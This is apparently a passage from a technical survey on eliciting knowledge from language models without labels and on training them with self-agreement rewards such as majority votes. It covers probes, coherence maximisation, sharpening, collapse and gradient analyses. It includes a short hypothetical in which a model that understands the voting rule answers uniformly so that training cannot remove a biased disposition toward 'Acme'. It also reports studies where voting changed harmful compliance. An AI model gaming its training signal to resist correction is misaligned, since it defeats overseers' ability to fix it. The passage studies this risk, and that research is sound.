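Suppose a probe outputs 0.8 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No". Averaging 0.8 with $1-0.3$ gives 0.75, so the answer is yes. Flipping the outputs to 0.2 and 0.7 gives an average of 0.25, so the answer is no. The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. The original confidence loss falls from 0.09 to 0.04, but only because it rewards probabilities near 0 and not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by squaring the smallest of $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1-p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$. The confidence loss is then 0.04 and the total loss 0.05 in both cases.

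The theorems show that these probes exist in principle, but not that a probe as simple as a weighted sum can express every rule, or that training would find a false one. Farquhar and colleagues say the result depends on the prompt, the training algorithm and the model, and they ran experiments to see what happens in practice.

### Which feature the probes learned

In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. They then trained 50 probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so those weights helped determine which feature each probe learned.

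A more realistic version added a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention was enough with Chinchilla, but a model also trained to follow instructions showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion. The same loss function therefore gave different results on different models.

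In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but were fairly accurate on other topics. Someone who checked only the other topics would have missed these errors.

A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the information needed for correct answers. But the consistency objective didn't reliably select that information.

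It is also hard to work out what a trained probe has learned. Farquhar and colleagues had inserted Alice's opinion themselves, yet they couldn't tell whether the probes tracked it or only detected whether two words in the prompt matched, because both explanations fit the results. If researchers can't settle this for a small probe and a feature they planted, an overseer has little hope of working out a model's standard from its billions of weights. This is a limit of current tools, and better ones might remove it.

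### The case for truth

Contrast-consistent search did work on ordinary prompts. Its defenders suggest this may be because truth is one of the few features that are both consistent and salient, meaning prominent in the model's activations. The objective could then select truth most of the time, even though many features satisfy it.

Salience seems to explain much of the probes' success. Farquhar and colleagues found that the probes' answers closely matched those from principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most and ignores consistency. They cite an estimate that this simpler method is 97–98% as effective. The consistency method can therefore be accurate where truth is prominent, but the standard for a correct answer then comes mainly from the model's activations, not from the written objective.

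Burns later argued that the competing features would be few enough to list, so people could pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Each of those sets of beliefs could be about as consistent as the truth. Neither side has counted the features, and even with a short list, someone would need outside evidence to choose the right feature.

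Consistency across many related questions might exclude more falsehoods than consistency between "yes" and "no". *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines coherence as the log-probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers, each conditional on those before it. The paper uses a model with 0.6 billion weights to evaluate GPT-5's solutions to difficult mathematics problems, some of which GPT-5 had written to be wrong but convincing. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it evaluated each solution individually, but the honest solutions gained more probability when evaluated alongside solutions to related problems. The deceptive solutions were written on request, so the test doesn't show that the method catches naturally occurring errors.

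The theory in the same paper explains where the standard comes from. Let $\chi_\phi(\pi^*)$ be the coherence of the complete set of correct answers $\pi^*$ under the starting model $\phi$. The guaranteed accuracy gets worse as this quantity grows:

$$G(\phi; \pi^*) = -2\chi_\phi(\pi^*) + \log_2 e.$$

The guarantee is therefore strongest when the starting model already assigns the correct answers a high joint probability. Qiu and colleagues say the pretrained model already contains the supervision. They argue that pretraining makes most coherent falsehoods improbable, but leave open whether it singles out one best set of answers. Their position supports the first two premises, even though they defend coherence as a route to truth.

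### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method at Anthropic that adds a stronger test of coherence to simple logical rules. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) searches for a set of labels $D$ with a high score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label $y_i$ from its question $x_i$ and all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

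Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on unit tests. The logical rule requires exactly one statement in each pair to be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless is coherent, but so is labeling lying and cheating as more harmless. The first set scores higher because of what the pretrained model has learned about the word "harmless", not because the formula favors honesty.

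The search usually starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally ones that lower it, which helps it recover from poor early choices.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking grade-school mathematics | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
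| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

The fourth task was to predict which of two blog posts was written by a man. The method and training on correct labels both reached about 80% accuracy, while people reached 60%.

Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies with the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an experimental assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and programming. These scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they aren't an independent measure of quality.

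This procedure is easier to audit than a confidence reward that changes at every update, because the labels exist before reinforcement learning starts and a person can read and dispute them. If the developer keeps the reward model, an auditor can also recompute the scores. The labels still aren't an independent standard, since they come from the model that the developer then trains.

Starting from entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy on the misconceptions task only moderately. Chance therefore affects the result less here than it did for the CCS probes, at least on a task where the model already has a clear concept for the method to find.

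Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected the method to fail. They preferred whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected good poetry with the sun. They conclude that the method can't elicit a concept that isn't salient to the pretrained model. They add that people would still need to check whether a model interprets a written principle as intended.

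### Newer tests with competing features

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of these methods on data that earlier work had mostly avoided. Instead of ICM, they used a related method that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's labels back to it as examples. Earlier work had found that this method's labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

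Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt for a mathematics problem included a character who agreed with one of the solutions. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The size of the error therefore seems to depend on how prominent the competing feature is to the model.

In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Almost every method that lacked correct labels for the task produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their factual correctness. The exceptions combined many probes based on principal components. An overseer who read the prompt would have thought the method was sorting true statements from false ones.

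Canavan and colleagues describe an earlier method that tries to correct for this by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. They say their limited trials of it don't change their conclusions. Combining several probes, or adding labels from easier tasks, helped only in some cases. Their experiments used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, so the size of the errors may differ on current models. They warn that these failures could go unnoticed in use, because developers turn to such methods when they have no correct labels for the task.

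### Sampling the starting answers

A practical objection is that a developer can discover the standard by running the starting model before training and seeing what it answers.

The objection is largely right for questions with short answers. Sampling 64 answers to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems would take 480,000 rollouts, about 9% of the number in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. The most common answers would form a provisional answer key that anyone could read. An overseer who found 15 listed as the answer to the handshake question could object before training reinforced it, without having to interpret the weights.

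The list would be least reliable where two answers are close. If the model gives one answer 52% of the time and another 48%, the less common answer would lead in about a third of samples of 64. Some leading answers may also change during training, as some must have in one of Zuo and colleagues' runs. How often a starting lead lasts is a question for the theory of self-agreement.

Sampling one question at a time can also mislead when the objective scores answers together. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a model chooses mayonnaise for both burgers and fries with a probability of 30%, and splits the other 70% equally among four combinations without mayonnaise. For burgers alone, mayonnaise has a probability of 30% and mustard 35%, so an inspector would expect mustard to beat mayonnaise. But maximising coherence selects mayonnaise for both, because that is the most probable combination.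 An inspector could sample whole combinations for two questions, but not for thousands.

Open-ended tasks are even harder to inspect. A model's 64 essays on one topic will probably all be different, so there is no most common answer to list. An inspector could score the essays with the confidence reward and read the highest-scoring ones, which might reveal an early preference for, say, repetition or a particular political view. This is worth doing, but it covers only what the starting model writes often enough to appear in the sample. Suppose one essay in 10,000 has an unusual feature that the reward scores very highly. Reading 1,000 essays gives about a 10% chance of seeing one. A run of 5.3 million rollouts would produce about 530 of them even if training never made them more common, so training would have many chances to reinforce the feature.

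Developers can make open-ended tasks easier to inspect by turning them into comparisons, as Wen and colleagues did with their 5,000 pairs. At two minutes a pair, one person could read them all in about a month, see which replies the labels favoured, and dispute individual choices. But the reward model trained on those labels also has to score replies unlike any in those pairs. To check those scores, the reader would have to test the reward model itself.

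## How self-agreement strengthens what the model already believes

Here, a model's "belief" is the answer or way of behaving to which its policy gives the most probability, whether or not the model has any understanding or conviction. An answer's probability is the total probability of all the rollouts that end in it. If five in eight of a model's rollouts on the handshake question end in 15, the model believes 15 in this sense. Similarly, a model that refuses a request more often than it complies believes in refusing.

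### From a majority to near-certainty

Reinforcement learning often balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from a reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The policy that does best on this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

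where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. He and colleagues apply this formula to majority voting, with the current policy as the reference at each step. A rollout that ends in the majority answer has a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies its probability by $e^{1/\beta}$. Every other rollout has a reward of 0 and keeps its probability until the division by $Z$. If the majority answer starts with a share $p$, its new share is

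$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Each step multiplies the odds on the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. In the handshake example, the odds on 15 start at 5 to 3. With $\beta = 1$, each step multiplies them by about 2.72, so the share of 15 goes from 0.625 to 0.82, 0.92 and 0.97. The share of the correct answer, 12, drops from 0.375 to 0.03 in three steps. If the model had started with 5 to 3 odds on 12 instead, the share of 12 would have risen to 0.97 in the same way.

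These shares are upper limits, since a real update moves only part of the way. The limit is also a poor guide to speed when the penalty is small. With $\beta = 0.1$, it allows the answer 15 to reach 99.997% in one step. In the four single-problem runs that He and colleagues used to check their theory, the majority answer gained probability at each of the first ten steps, but its share was still about half or less after 15 steps and reached 80% to 91% by step 20.

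The sharpening theorem shows that, under two assumptions, repeating the update makes the majority answer's share converge to 1. Rollouts that reach the majority answer keep the same probabilities relative to each other. If careful reasoning was twice as common as careless reasoning among the rollouts that ended in 15, it is still twice as common in the limit. In this result, the model therefore becomes more likely to give the majority answer without getting better at reasoning towards it.

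The proof assumes that each update moves the majority answer's share at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its upper limit. Assuming only that each update raises the share isn't enough, because the share could rise at every step and still level off at 0.8. The fraction also affects how fast the share rises. With $\beta = 1$ and the share already close to 1, a full step leaves 37% of the remaining gap, while a step that covers a tenth of the distance to the upper limit leaves about 94%.

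The other assumption is that the majority answer never changes. He and colleagues argue that this holds with enough rollouts, because the sampled majority will then match the policy's most probable answer, and each update makes that answer more probable. The assumption held in their four runs, but it is less certain to hold with the smaller groups of rollouts used in ordinary training, especially when two answers start with similar probabilities.

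### Twenty-five problems, trained one at a time

He and colleagues extend the theory to confidence rewards, which also make probable outputs more probable. To test this, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, separately on each of 25 randomly chosen problems from MATH-500. Each problem got 100 passes with eight rollouts per pass, and the reward was the average log-probability of a rollout's tokens. They then tracked whether the model's greedy answer was correct. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it involves no chance.

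In 22 of the 25 cases, training strengthened the starting preference, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, the greedy answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. In the two cases that improved, it usually was, even though the greedy answer started out wrong.

A model's greedy answer can change without its belief changing. Suppose a model starts the handshake problem by counting all pairs 60% of the time, and then answers 15 in 55% of those attempts and 12 in the rest. In the other 40%, it draws a diagram and always answers 12. Greedy decoding follows the most common opening and gives 15, but 12 has 67% of the total probability. Training that moved the greedy answer to 12 would strengthen the belief the model already had.

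Training that strengthens a model's mistakes on some problems can still correct its answers on others. He and colleagues trained the same model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward rollout was usually wrong. They then tested it on the two problems that had improved in the earlier experiment, neither of which was used in this training. Both greedy answers again went from wrong to right. Training seems to have concentrated the model's probabilities beyond the problems it trained on, which helps on any problem where the most probable answer is correct.

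Larger runs support a similar reading. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports results for two models trained on MATH-500 with a voting method. After training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90% of the problems that its majority vote had gotten right before training, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved nearly all of them. Both also solved some problems that the starting majority had gotten wrong. The starting majority is therefore a good guide to what a model will solve after training, but not a strict limit.

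### Why more rollouts don't correct a wrong majority

If eight rollouts can produce a misleading vote, it is natural to try 64. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* explains when this helps by splitting the error of a vote into two parts. Population bias, $B$, is 1 if the policy's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Sampling variation, $V$, is the chance that a finite set of rollouts elects a different answer from the most probable one. For a question with two possible answers, the chance $U$ that the vote rewards the wrong answer is exactly

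$$U = B + (1 - 2B)\,V.$$

So the error is $V$ when the policy's belief is right and $1 - V$ when it is wrong. More rollouts reduce $V$ and leave $B$ alone. In the handshake example, with 12 and 15 as the only answers:

| Rollouts in the vote | Chance of rewarding 15 if the model gives 12 with probability 62.5% | Chance of rewarding 15 if the model gives 12 with probability 37.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22% | 78% |
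| 33 | 7% | 93% |
| 65 | 2% | 98% |

Extra rollouts help when the model is already right, but when it is wrong, they remove the lucky votes that could have corrected it. With three or more possible answers, the formula no longer holds exactly, because a vote for something other than the model's most common wrong answer can still be wrong.

The policy's own outputs can't show whether the majority answer to a question is right, because a vote of 60 to 5 looks the same either way. In one run on the 2025 AIME, agreement rose towards 100% while nearly all the rewarded answers were wrong. A developer can limit the damage from sampling variation by making smaller updates where the vote was narrow. A method that combined this with other changes matched or beat the best of three rivals in 24 of 30 comparisons. But a narrow vote is only a sign of an unreliable sample, so smaller updates don't help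 when a large majority is wrong, which only evidence from outside the model can reveal.

### The early race between two answers

Sampling variation matters most when two answers are close, since a few lucky votes can then put the runner-up ahead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely the runner-up is to win eventually, and proves that the most probable answer gains on every other answer in an average update. The runner-up therefore needs lucky votes early, before the leader's advantage has grown.

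Let $\zeta_0$ be the starting gap between the two answers, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the simplest version of the law, where each answer has its own adjustable logit,

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The effective step $\eta$ combines the learning rate with how strongly the gap responds to a change in the weights, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. The runner-up wins if the random noise accumulated over the early votes exceeds the leader's head start.

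For two answers, eight rollouts and rewards not divided by their standard deviation, the noise formula gives $\bar\sigma \approx 0.49$. The runner-up then has roughly the following chances.

| Starting shares | Effective step of 0.1 | Effective step of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% and 48% | 30% | 5% |
| 55% and 45% | 10% | under 1% |
| 62.5% and 37.5% | under 1% | practically zero |

An answer that starts in the minority can win many individual votes and still have almost no chance of becoming the model's dominant answer. The correct handshake answer, which starts at 37.5%, wins about one in seven of the first eight-rollout votes, but the updates from the other votes soon make it rare. Smaller update steps favour the leading answer because training averages over more votes before the gap between the answers grows. The sharpening theorem describes the same process without random variation in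 the votes, so the starting majority always wins.

The law is harder to apply to a network, because the network's answers share weights. An update that lowers the probability of a third answer can also lower the probability of one of the two leaders, and this spillover can favour the runner-up. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Hwang and colleagues measured a median shift size of 0.73 standard deviations of the noise. A shift of that size would turn a 30% chance for the runner-up into about 58% or about 10%, depending on its direction. To work out the odds, an overseer therefore needs the starting weights as well as the starting shares, because the weights determine how a change in one answer affects the others.

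### Forecasting the winner

Hwang and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 500 questions per model from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on one question at a time until one answer letter reached a probability of 95%, which they treated as lock-in. In groups of questions that they kept training on for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the leader on any of the 1,792 questions that had locked in.

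Before training anything, the researchers simulated each run 2,000 times from the starting weights and saved the forecasts. They compared these with forecasts from a statistical model that used the starting gap, the largest probability and the entropy. The statistical model had an advantage because it was fitted to the actual outcomes. They scored both with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the simulation scored 0.117 and the fitted model about 0.183. The simulation also scored better for the two smaller models and under other training settings.

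The comparison covered only runs with a forecast chance between 1% and 99% that the leader would lose. The forecasts ranked these questions well, but the probabilities were too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for the largest, and Hwang and colleagues don't claim that they are calibrated. The models answered with single letters and no reasoning beforehand, and the training had no clipping and no penalty for moving away from a reference policy. It is still unknown whether forecasts would work as well for runs with long reasoning.

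Within these limits, Hwang and colleagues could predict which answers would win without knowing which were correct, because correctness plays no part in the process. The outcome depends on the starting weights, the training settings and chance in the early votes. Two developers could train the same checkpoint on the same questions and end up with models that are highly confident in different answers, though neither run received evidence about which was right. On 113 of the 500 questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's leading answer was wrong and its runner-up was right, so training can either reinforce a mistake or correct it, depending on which answer wins.

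A developer can also use the forecast to decide which questions to label with correct answers. Labels are most useful where it's unclear which answer training will strengthen, or where the answer it will probably strengthen looks doubtful. The simulation can find the unclear cases before training begins, but it can't detect when the model is confidently wrong, so someone still has to check the answers.

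### Refusals and harmful compliance

Beliefs about conduct can grow stronger in the same way. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained five small Qwen and Llama models on competition mathematics with majority votes. They added 60 harmful requests from one of three collections for every 100 mathematics problems, and trained each model for 250 steps. They then used another model to measure how often the trained model complied with unseen harmful requests from the same collection.

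| Model | First collection | Second collection | Third collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that voting strengthens whichever behaviour dominates. The evidence is strong for refusals, which dominated at the start in 12 of the 15 cases. Harmful compliance fell in 11 of those and stayed at 1% in the twelfth. The evidence that voting strengthens harmful compliance is much weaker. Harmful compliance dominated at the start in the remaining three cases but rose in only one, from 82% to 94%. In another, it fell from 74% to zero.

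Khattar and colleagues trace this imbalance to the program's vote counting, which used the last token of each response as the answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful responses end in many different ways. If 16 of 64 responses refuse with the same ending and the other 48 comply with 48 different endings, refusal wins the vote with a quarter of the responses. The counting rule therefore affects which belief training strengthens, and an auditor needs to know the rule to tell what the objective favoured.

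Compliance also fell by more than separate majority votes on each request would explain. If a model complies with 22% of requests because compliance is the majority answer to those requests, strengthening each majority would keep the figure near 22%. Refusal must have spread from some requests to others through the shared weights, and the counting rule may have contributed.

Training on mathematics alone left harmful compliance within 3 percentage points of its starting value in 13 of 15 cases; in one of the other two, it fell by 30 points. Adding 50 harmless instructions raised harmful compliance on the first collection by 2 to 16 points in all five models. Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding the models for following instructions made them more willing to follow harmful ones too. A developer who checked only the training prompts would have found nothing harmful.

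Adding harmful requests to the training strengthened refusals but reduced accuracy on mathematics problems. In every case, accuracy was 1.5 to 14 percentage points lower than after the same training on mathematics alone. In the logs, models reused stock phrases across unrelated problems.

### An unwanted disposition on a few prompts

Suppose a model has learned to favour an insurance company called Acme. When users ask it to choose between Acme and a better rival, it recommends Acme in 80% of its answers. The developer trains it on 10,000 questions, 20 of which happen to ask for this choice, and uses majority votes as the reward.

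On those 20 prompts, nearly every vote rewards recommending Acme. With $\beta = 1$, the upper limit on Acme's share rises from 80% to 92%, 97% and then 99% over three steps. The logged rewards are high and rising, just as they are for questions where the model is becoming more reliably correct.

Now suppose the developer uses an answer key that covers only the other 9,980 questions. Training never scores a recommendation of Acme, so it doesn't directly strengthen or weaken the disposition. It could still do so indirectly. Khattar and colleagues' mathematics-only runs, which used votes instead of a key, suggest that behaviour on prompts outside the training set often changes little but sometimes changes a lot.

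The comparison reverses if the model recommends Acme in 20% of its answers. Voting would then make the recommendation rarer on those prompts, much as it reduced harmful compliance where most answers were refusals. The limited answer key would leave the recommendation about as frequent as before. Self-agreement can therefore remove a fault that is occasional, even though it entrenches faults that are common.

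Developers are also more likely to include the 20 prompts when they use votes, because unlabelled questions take so little work to add. Nobody has to consider what a good answer would be. If developers used an answer key instead, someone would have to decide which company the model should recommend. That person might choose wrongly, but would have considered the question and left an entry that others could dispute.

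Tom Everitt and other researchers have studied what they call reward tampering, in which an agent might change the function that computes its reward, or the information that function receives, to get a high reward more easily. One remedy they discuss is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by planning to change it.

Majority voting gives the policy influence over its reward without any such plan, because the policy's own votes decide which answer the fixed rule rewards. GRPO credits a rollout only with its own reward, not with its effect on later votes, but each update that makes Acme more common also makes it more likely to win the next vote. The remedy for scheming agents doesn't help here, because the feedback is part of the training method.

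A model that understood the voting rule could also exploit it on purpose, though none of these experiments tested for this. If it recommended Acme every time, all its rollouts would get the same reward, so GRPO would have no reward differences to learn from and the disposition to recommend Acme would remain. This would also work against an answer key that covered the prompt. But with sixteen rollouts, the log would show sixteen zeros under the answer key, which an auditor could notice, and sixteen ones under the vote.

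## When the recorded reward stops tracking accuracy

Developers usually follow a training run by plotting the average reward at each step. With an answer key, this average is the share of training rollouts that are correct. With majority voting, it is the average share of rollouts that give the most common answer. The handshake question contributes 0.625 when five of eight rollouts end in 15, and 1 when all eight end in 15 or all eight end in 12. An overseer who sees only that the curve is rising can tell that the model's answers agree more than before, but not whether they are right.

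### A thousand steps of majority voting

To see how far agreement and accuracy can diverge, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems, once with rewards from majority votes and once with rewards from the answer key. They tested both models on AIME and AMC problems. Early in training, the model trained on votes matched or beat the one trained on the answer key. Later, its reward kept rising while its test accuracy fell.

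Reward accuracy fell too, but the evidence that the model got worse is the fall in test accuracy, because reward accuracy can drop even when the model answers no worse than before. In the earlier example of eight wrong attempts at the handshake question, reward accuracy was 75% because only the two attempts that agreed on 15 were wrongly rewarded. If training then makes all eight end in 15, all eight are wrongly rewarded and reward accuracy drops to zero, although the model was already getting the question wrong every time.

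He et al. tried to prevent the decline by varying the sampling temperature, the number of updates per batch, the penalty for moving away from a reference policy and the number of rollouts per question. The penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps. More rollouts made the model collapse sooner, within 180 steps with 32 per question and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

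One deliberately extreme run used a single set of votes on 1,024 questions for 1,024 updates, without new votes. The reward reached a perfect 1.0, while accuracy on all three tests fell to zero. Nobody would train a model this way on purpose, but the run shows that a perfect reward doesn't guarantee accuracy.

He et al. call eventual collapse inevitable, which is a stronger claim than their results support. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout the run, while the reward accuracy of an ordinary Qwen model of the same size fell to nearly zero by step 200. The stronger model might have collapsed later. The experiments do establish that the reward can rise whether or not its accuracy collapses, and that the time to failure varies a great deal between models.

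### Short answers, repetition and slow decline

Other internal-state rewards also stopped tracking accuracy, in ways that follow from their formulas. Rewarding the probability of the whole rollout favours short answers, so the model learned to write overly brief ones.

Rewards that average over tokens, such as negative average entropy, led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict and lowers the average entropy. For example, if a 100-token answer has an average entropy of 0.5 and the model adds 300 tokens of repetition with an entropy of 0.01 each, the average falls to about 0.13. The reward rises from −0.5 to about −0.13, even though the answer is no more likely to be right.

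Plotting answer length or reading a few rollouts would probably reveal both of these failures. Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. That makes them better rewards, but their failures are also harder to spot because the text may not change suddenly.

### Why small question sets held up

Collapse also depended on how many questions the model trained on. He et al. ran 600 steps of majority voting, with 32 questions per step, on sets of 32 to 16,384 questions. Training was stable with 32 or 128 questions, but the reward separated from accuracy with 512 or more. In three repetitions, the 32-question runs never collapsed and the 512-question runs always did.

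Every run had the same number of updates, so extra training doesn't explain why the runs with larger sets failed. A run with 32 questions used each one 600 times, while a run with 16,384 used each about once. He and colleagues suggest that the small sets changed the model's answers to particular questions without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that the policy trained on 512 questions moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32.

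This favours test-time training, in which a developer adapts a model to the questions it has to answer. On 40 AMC problems, agreement and accuracy both rose and then levelled off. But the boundary between 128 and 512 comes from one small model trained for 600 steps, so it isn't a safe limit for other runs.

The oddest result came from training on 32 questions chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong and fairly common. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the answer key and agreement was still rising, but the model's scores on the AIME and AMC had improved. An auditor who checked every training label would have found nearly all of them wrong and might reasonably have stopped a run that was improving those scores.

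### How wrong votes can produce the right update

The sharpening theorem can't explain this improvement because it treats each question separately, with training strengthening whichever answer leads. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) analyzes the whole batch instead. Each question contributes a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the model's weights, and training adds the gradients together before updating the weights. Since all questions share the same weights, the combined update affects the model's answers to all of them.

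At ordinary batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question came from that question's own gradient, and the rest came from the other questions. In the first batch of one run, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, so their own votes pushed the model towards the wrong answer. By a first-order estimate, the combined update still made correct rollouts more likely on 82% of these questions.

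This works only if the errors point in different directions. Correct rewards share some direction across questions, perhaps because careful algebra helps with many problems, so the useful part of the sum grows in proportion to the number of questions, $B$. If the wrong rewards have nothing in common, they partly cancel, and the errors grow only in proportion to $\sqrt{B}$.

Wilson and colleagues express this as the size of the misdirected part of the update, $R$, relative to the update an answer key would give:

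$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions whose majority answer is wrong, $s_e$ is the typical size of the errors, and $s_g$ is the typical size of the answer-key gradients. The alignment $\rho_e$ measures how much the errors on different questions point in the same direction, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the answer-key gradients.

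Suppose 30% of majorities are wrong, the errors are as large as the correct gradients, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to the value measured for one model. If the errors are unrelated, increasing the batch from 256 to 2,560 questions removes most of the damage, lowering $R$ from 0.22 to 0.08. If the errors are as aligned with one another as the correct gradients are, the same increase lowers $R$ only from 0.35 to 0.31.

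### The same error rate with opposite results

In the clearest test, Wilson and colleagues took rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and deliberately reversed a share of the correct rewards. In one version, they chose which rewards to reverse at random. In the other, they marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct, which biased the rewards towards short answers in the same way on every question.

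They then measured the cosine of the angle between the expected update and the one from the intact key. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The estimates can come out slightly above 1 because they include a correction for sampling noise.

| Reward | Rewards that differ from the key | Cosine with the key's update |
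|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Key, about 20% reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Key, about 20% reversed by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Key, about 30% reversed at random | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Key, about 30% reversed by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty | Not applicable | 0.90 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | Not applicable | 0.97 |
| Learned reward model | Not applicable | 0.98 |

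The update kept its direction when 30% of rewards were reversed at random, but it pointed slightly away from the correct direction when nearly the same share were reversed according to length. The estimate for 30% random errors is too noisy for a confidence interval, but it agrees with the theory. Reversing each reward with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies the expected update by $1-2\varepsilon$, so a 30% error rate shrinks it to 40% of its size without changing its direction. This factor is $J$ from the discussion of imperfect checkers, with both error rates set to 30%.

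But $J$ describes the strength of the signal only when the checker's errors don't depend on anything about the answer besides its correctness. Two checkers can have the same false-positive and false-negative rates, and so the same $J$, even though training with one slowly improves the model's mathematics and training with the other makes it write less.

Majority votes behaved like the random errors, with a cosine between 0.997 and 1.013 across five Qwen and Llama models. Self-certainty, which rewards confidence, did less well. Its cosine was only 0.76 to 0.79 on two instruction-tuned Llama models, even after an adjustment for length. It favours confident answers on every question, so its errors have something in common. The learned reward model also fell slightly short for a similar reason, although its reward is external.

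### Where the equivalence ends

These comparisons leave out some of the questions on which voting is most likely to do harm. When every rollout is wrong, the answer key contributes nothing to the update, so Wilson and colleagues had no correct direction to compare with and dropped the question. Voting can still reward the most common wrong answer on such questions. In one batch for their main model, they kept 164 of 256 questions. The excluded questions include some that every rollout got right, where voting does no harm, but the reported cosines don't measure the effect of voting on the rest.

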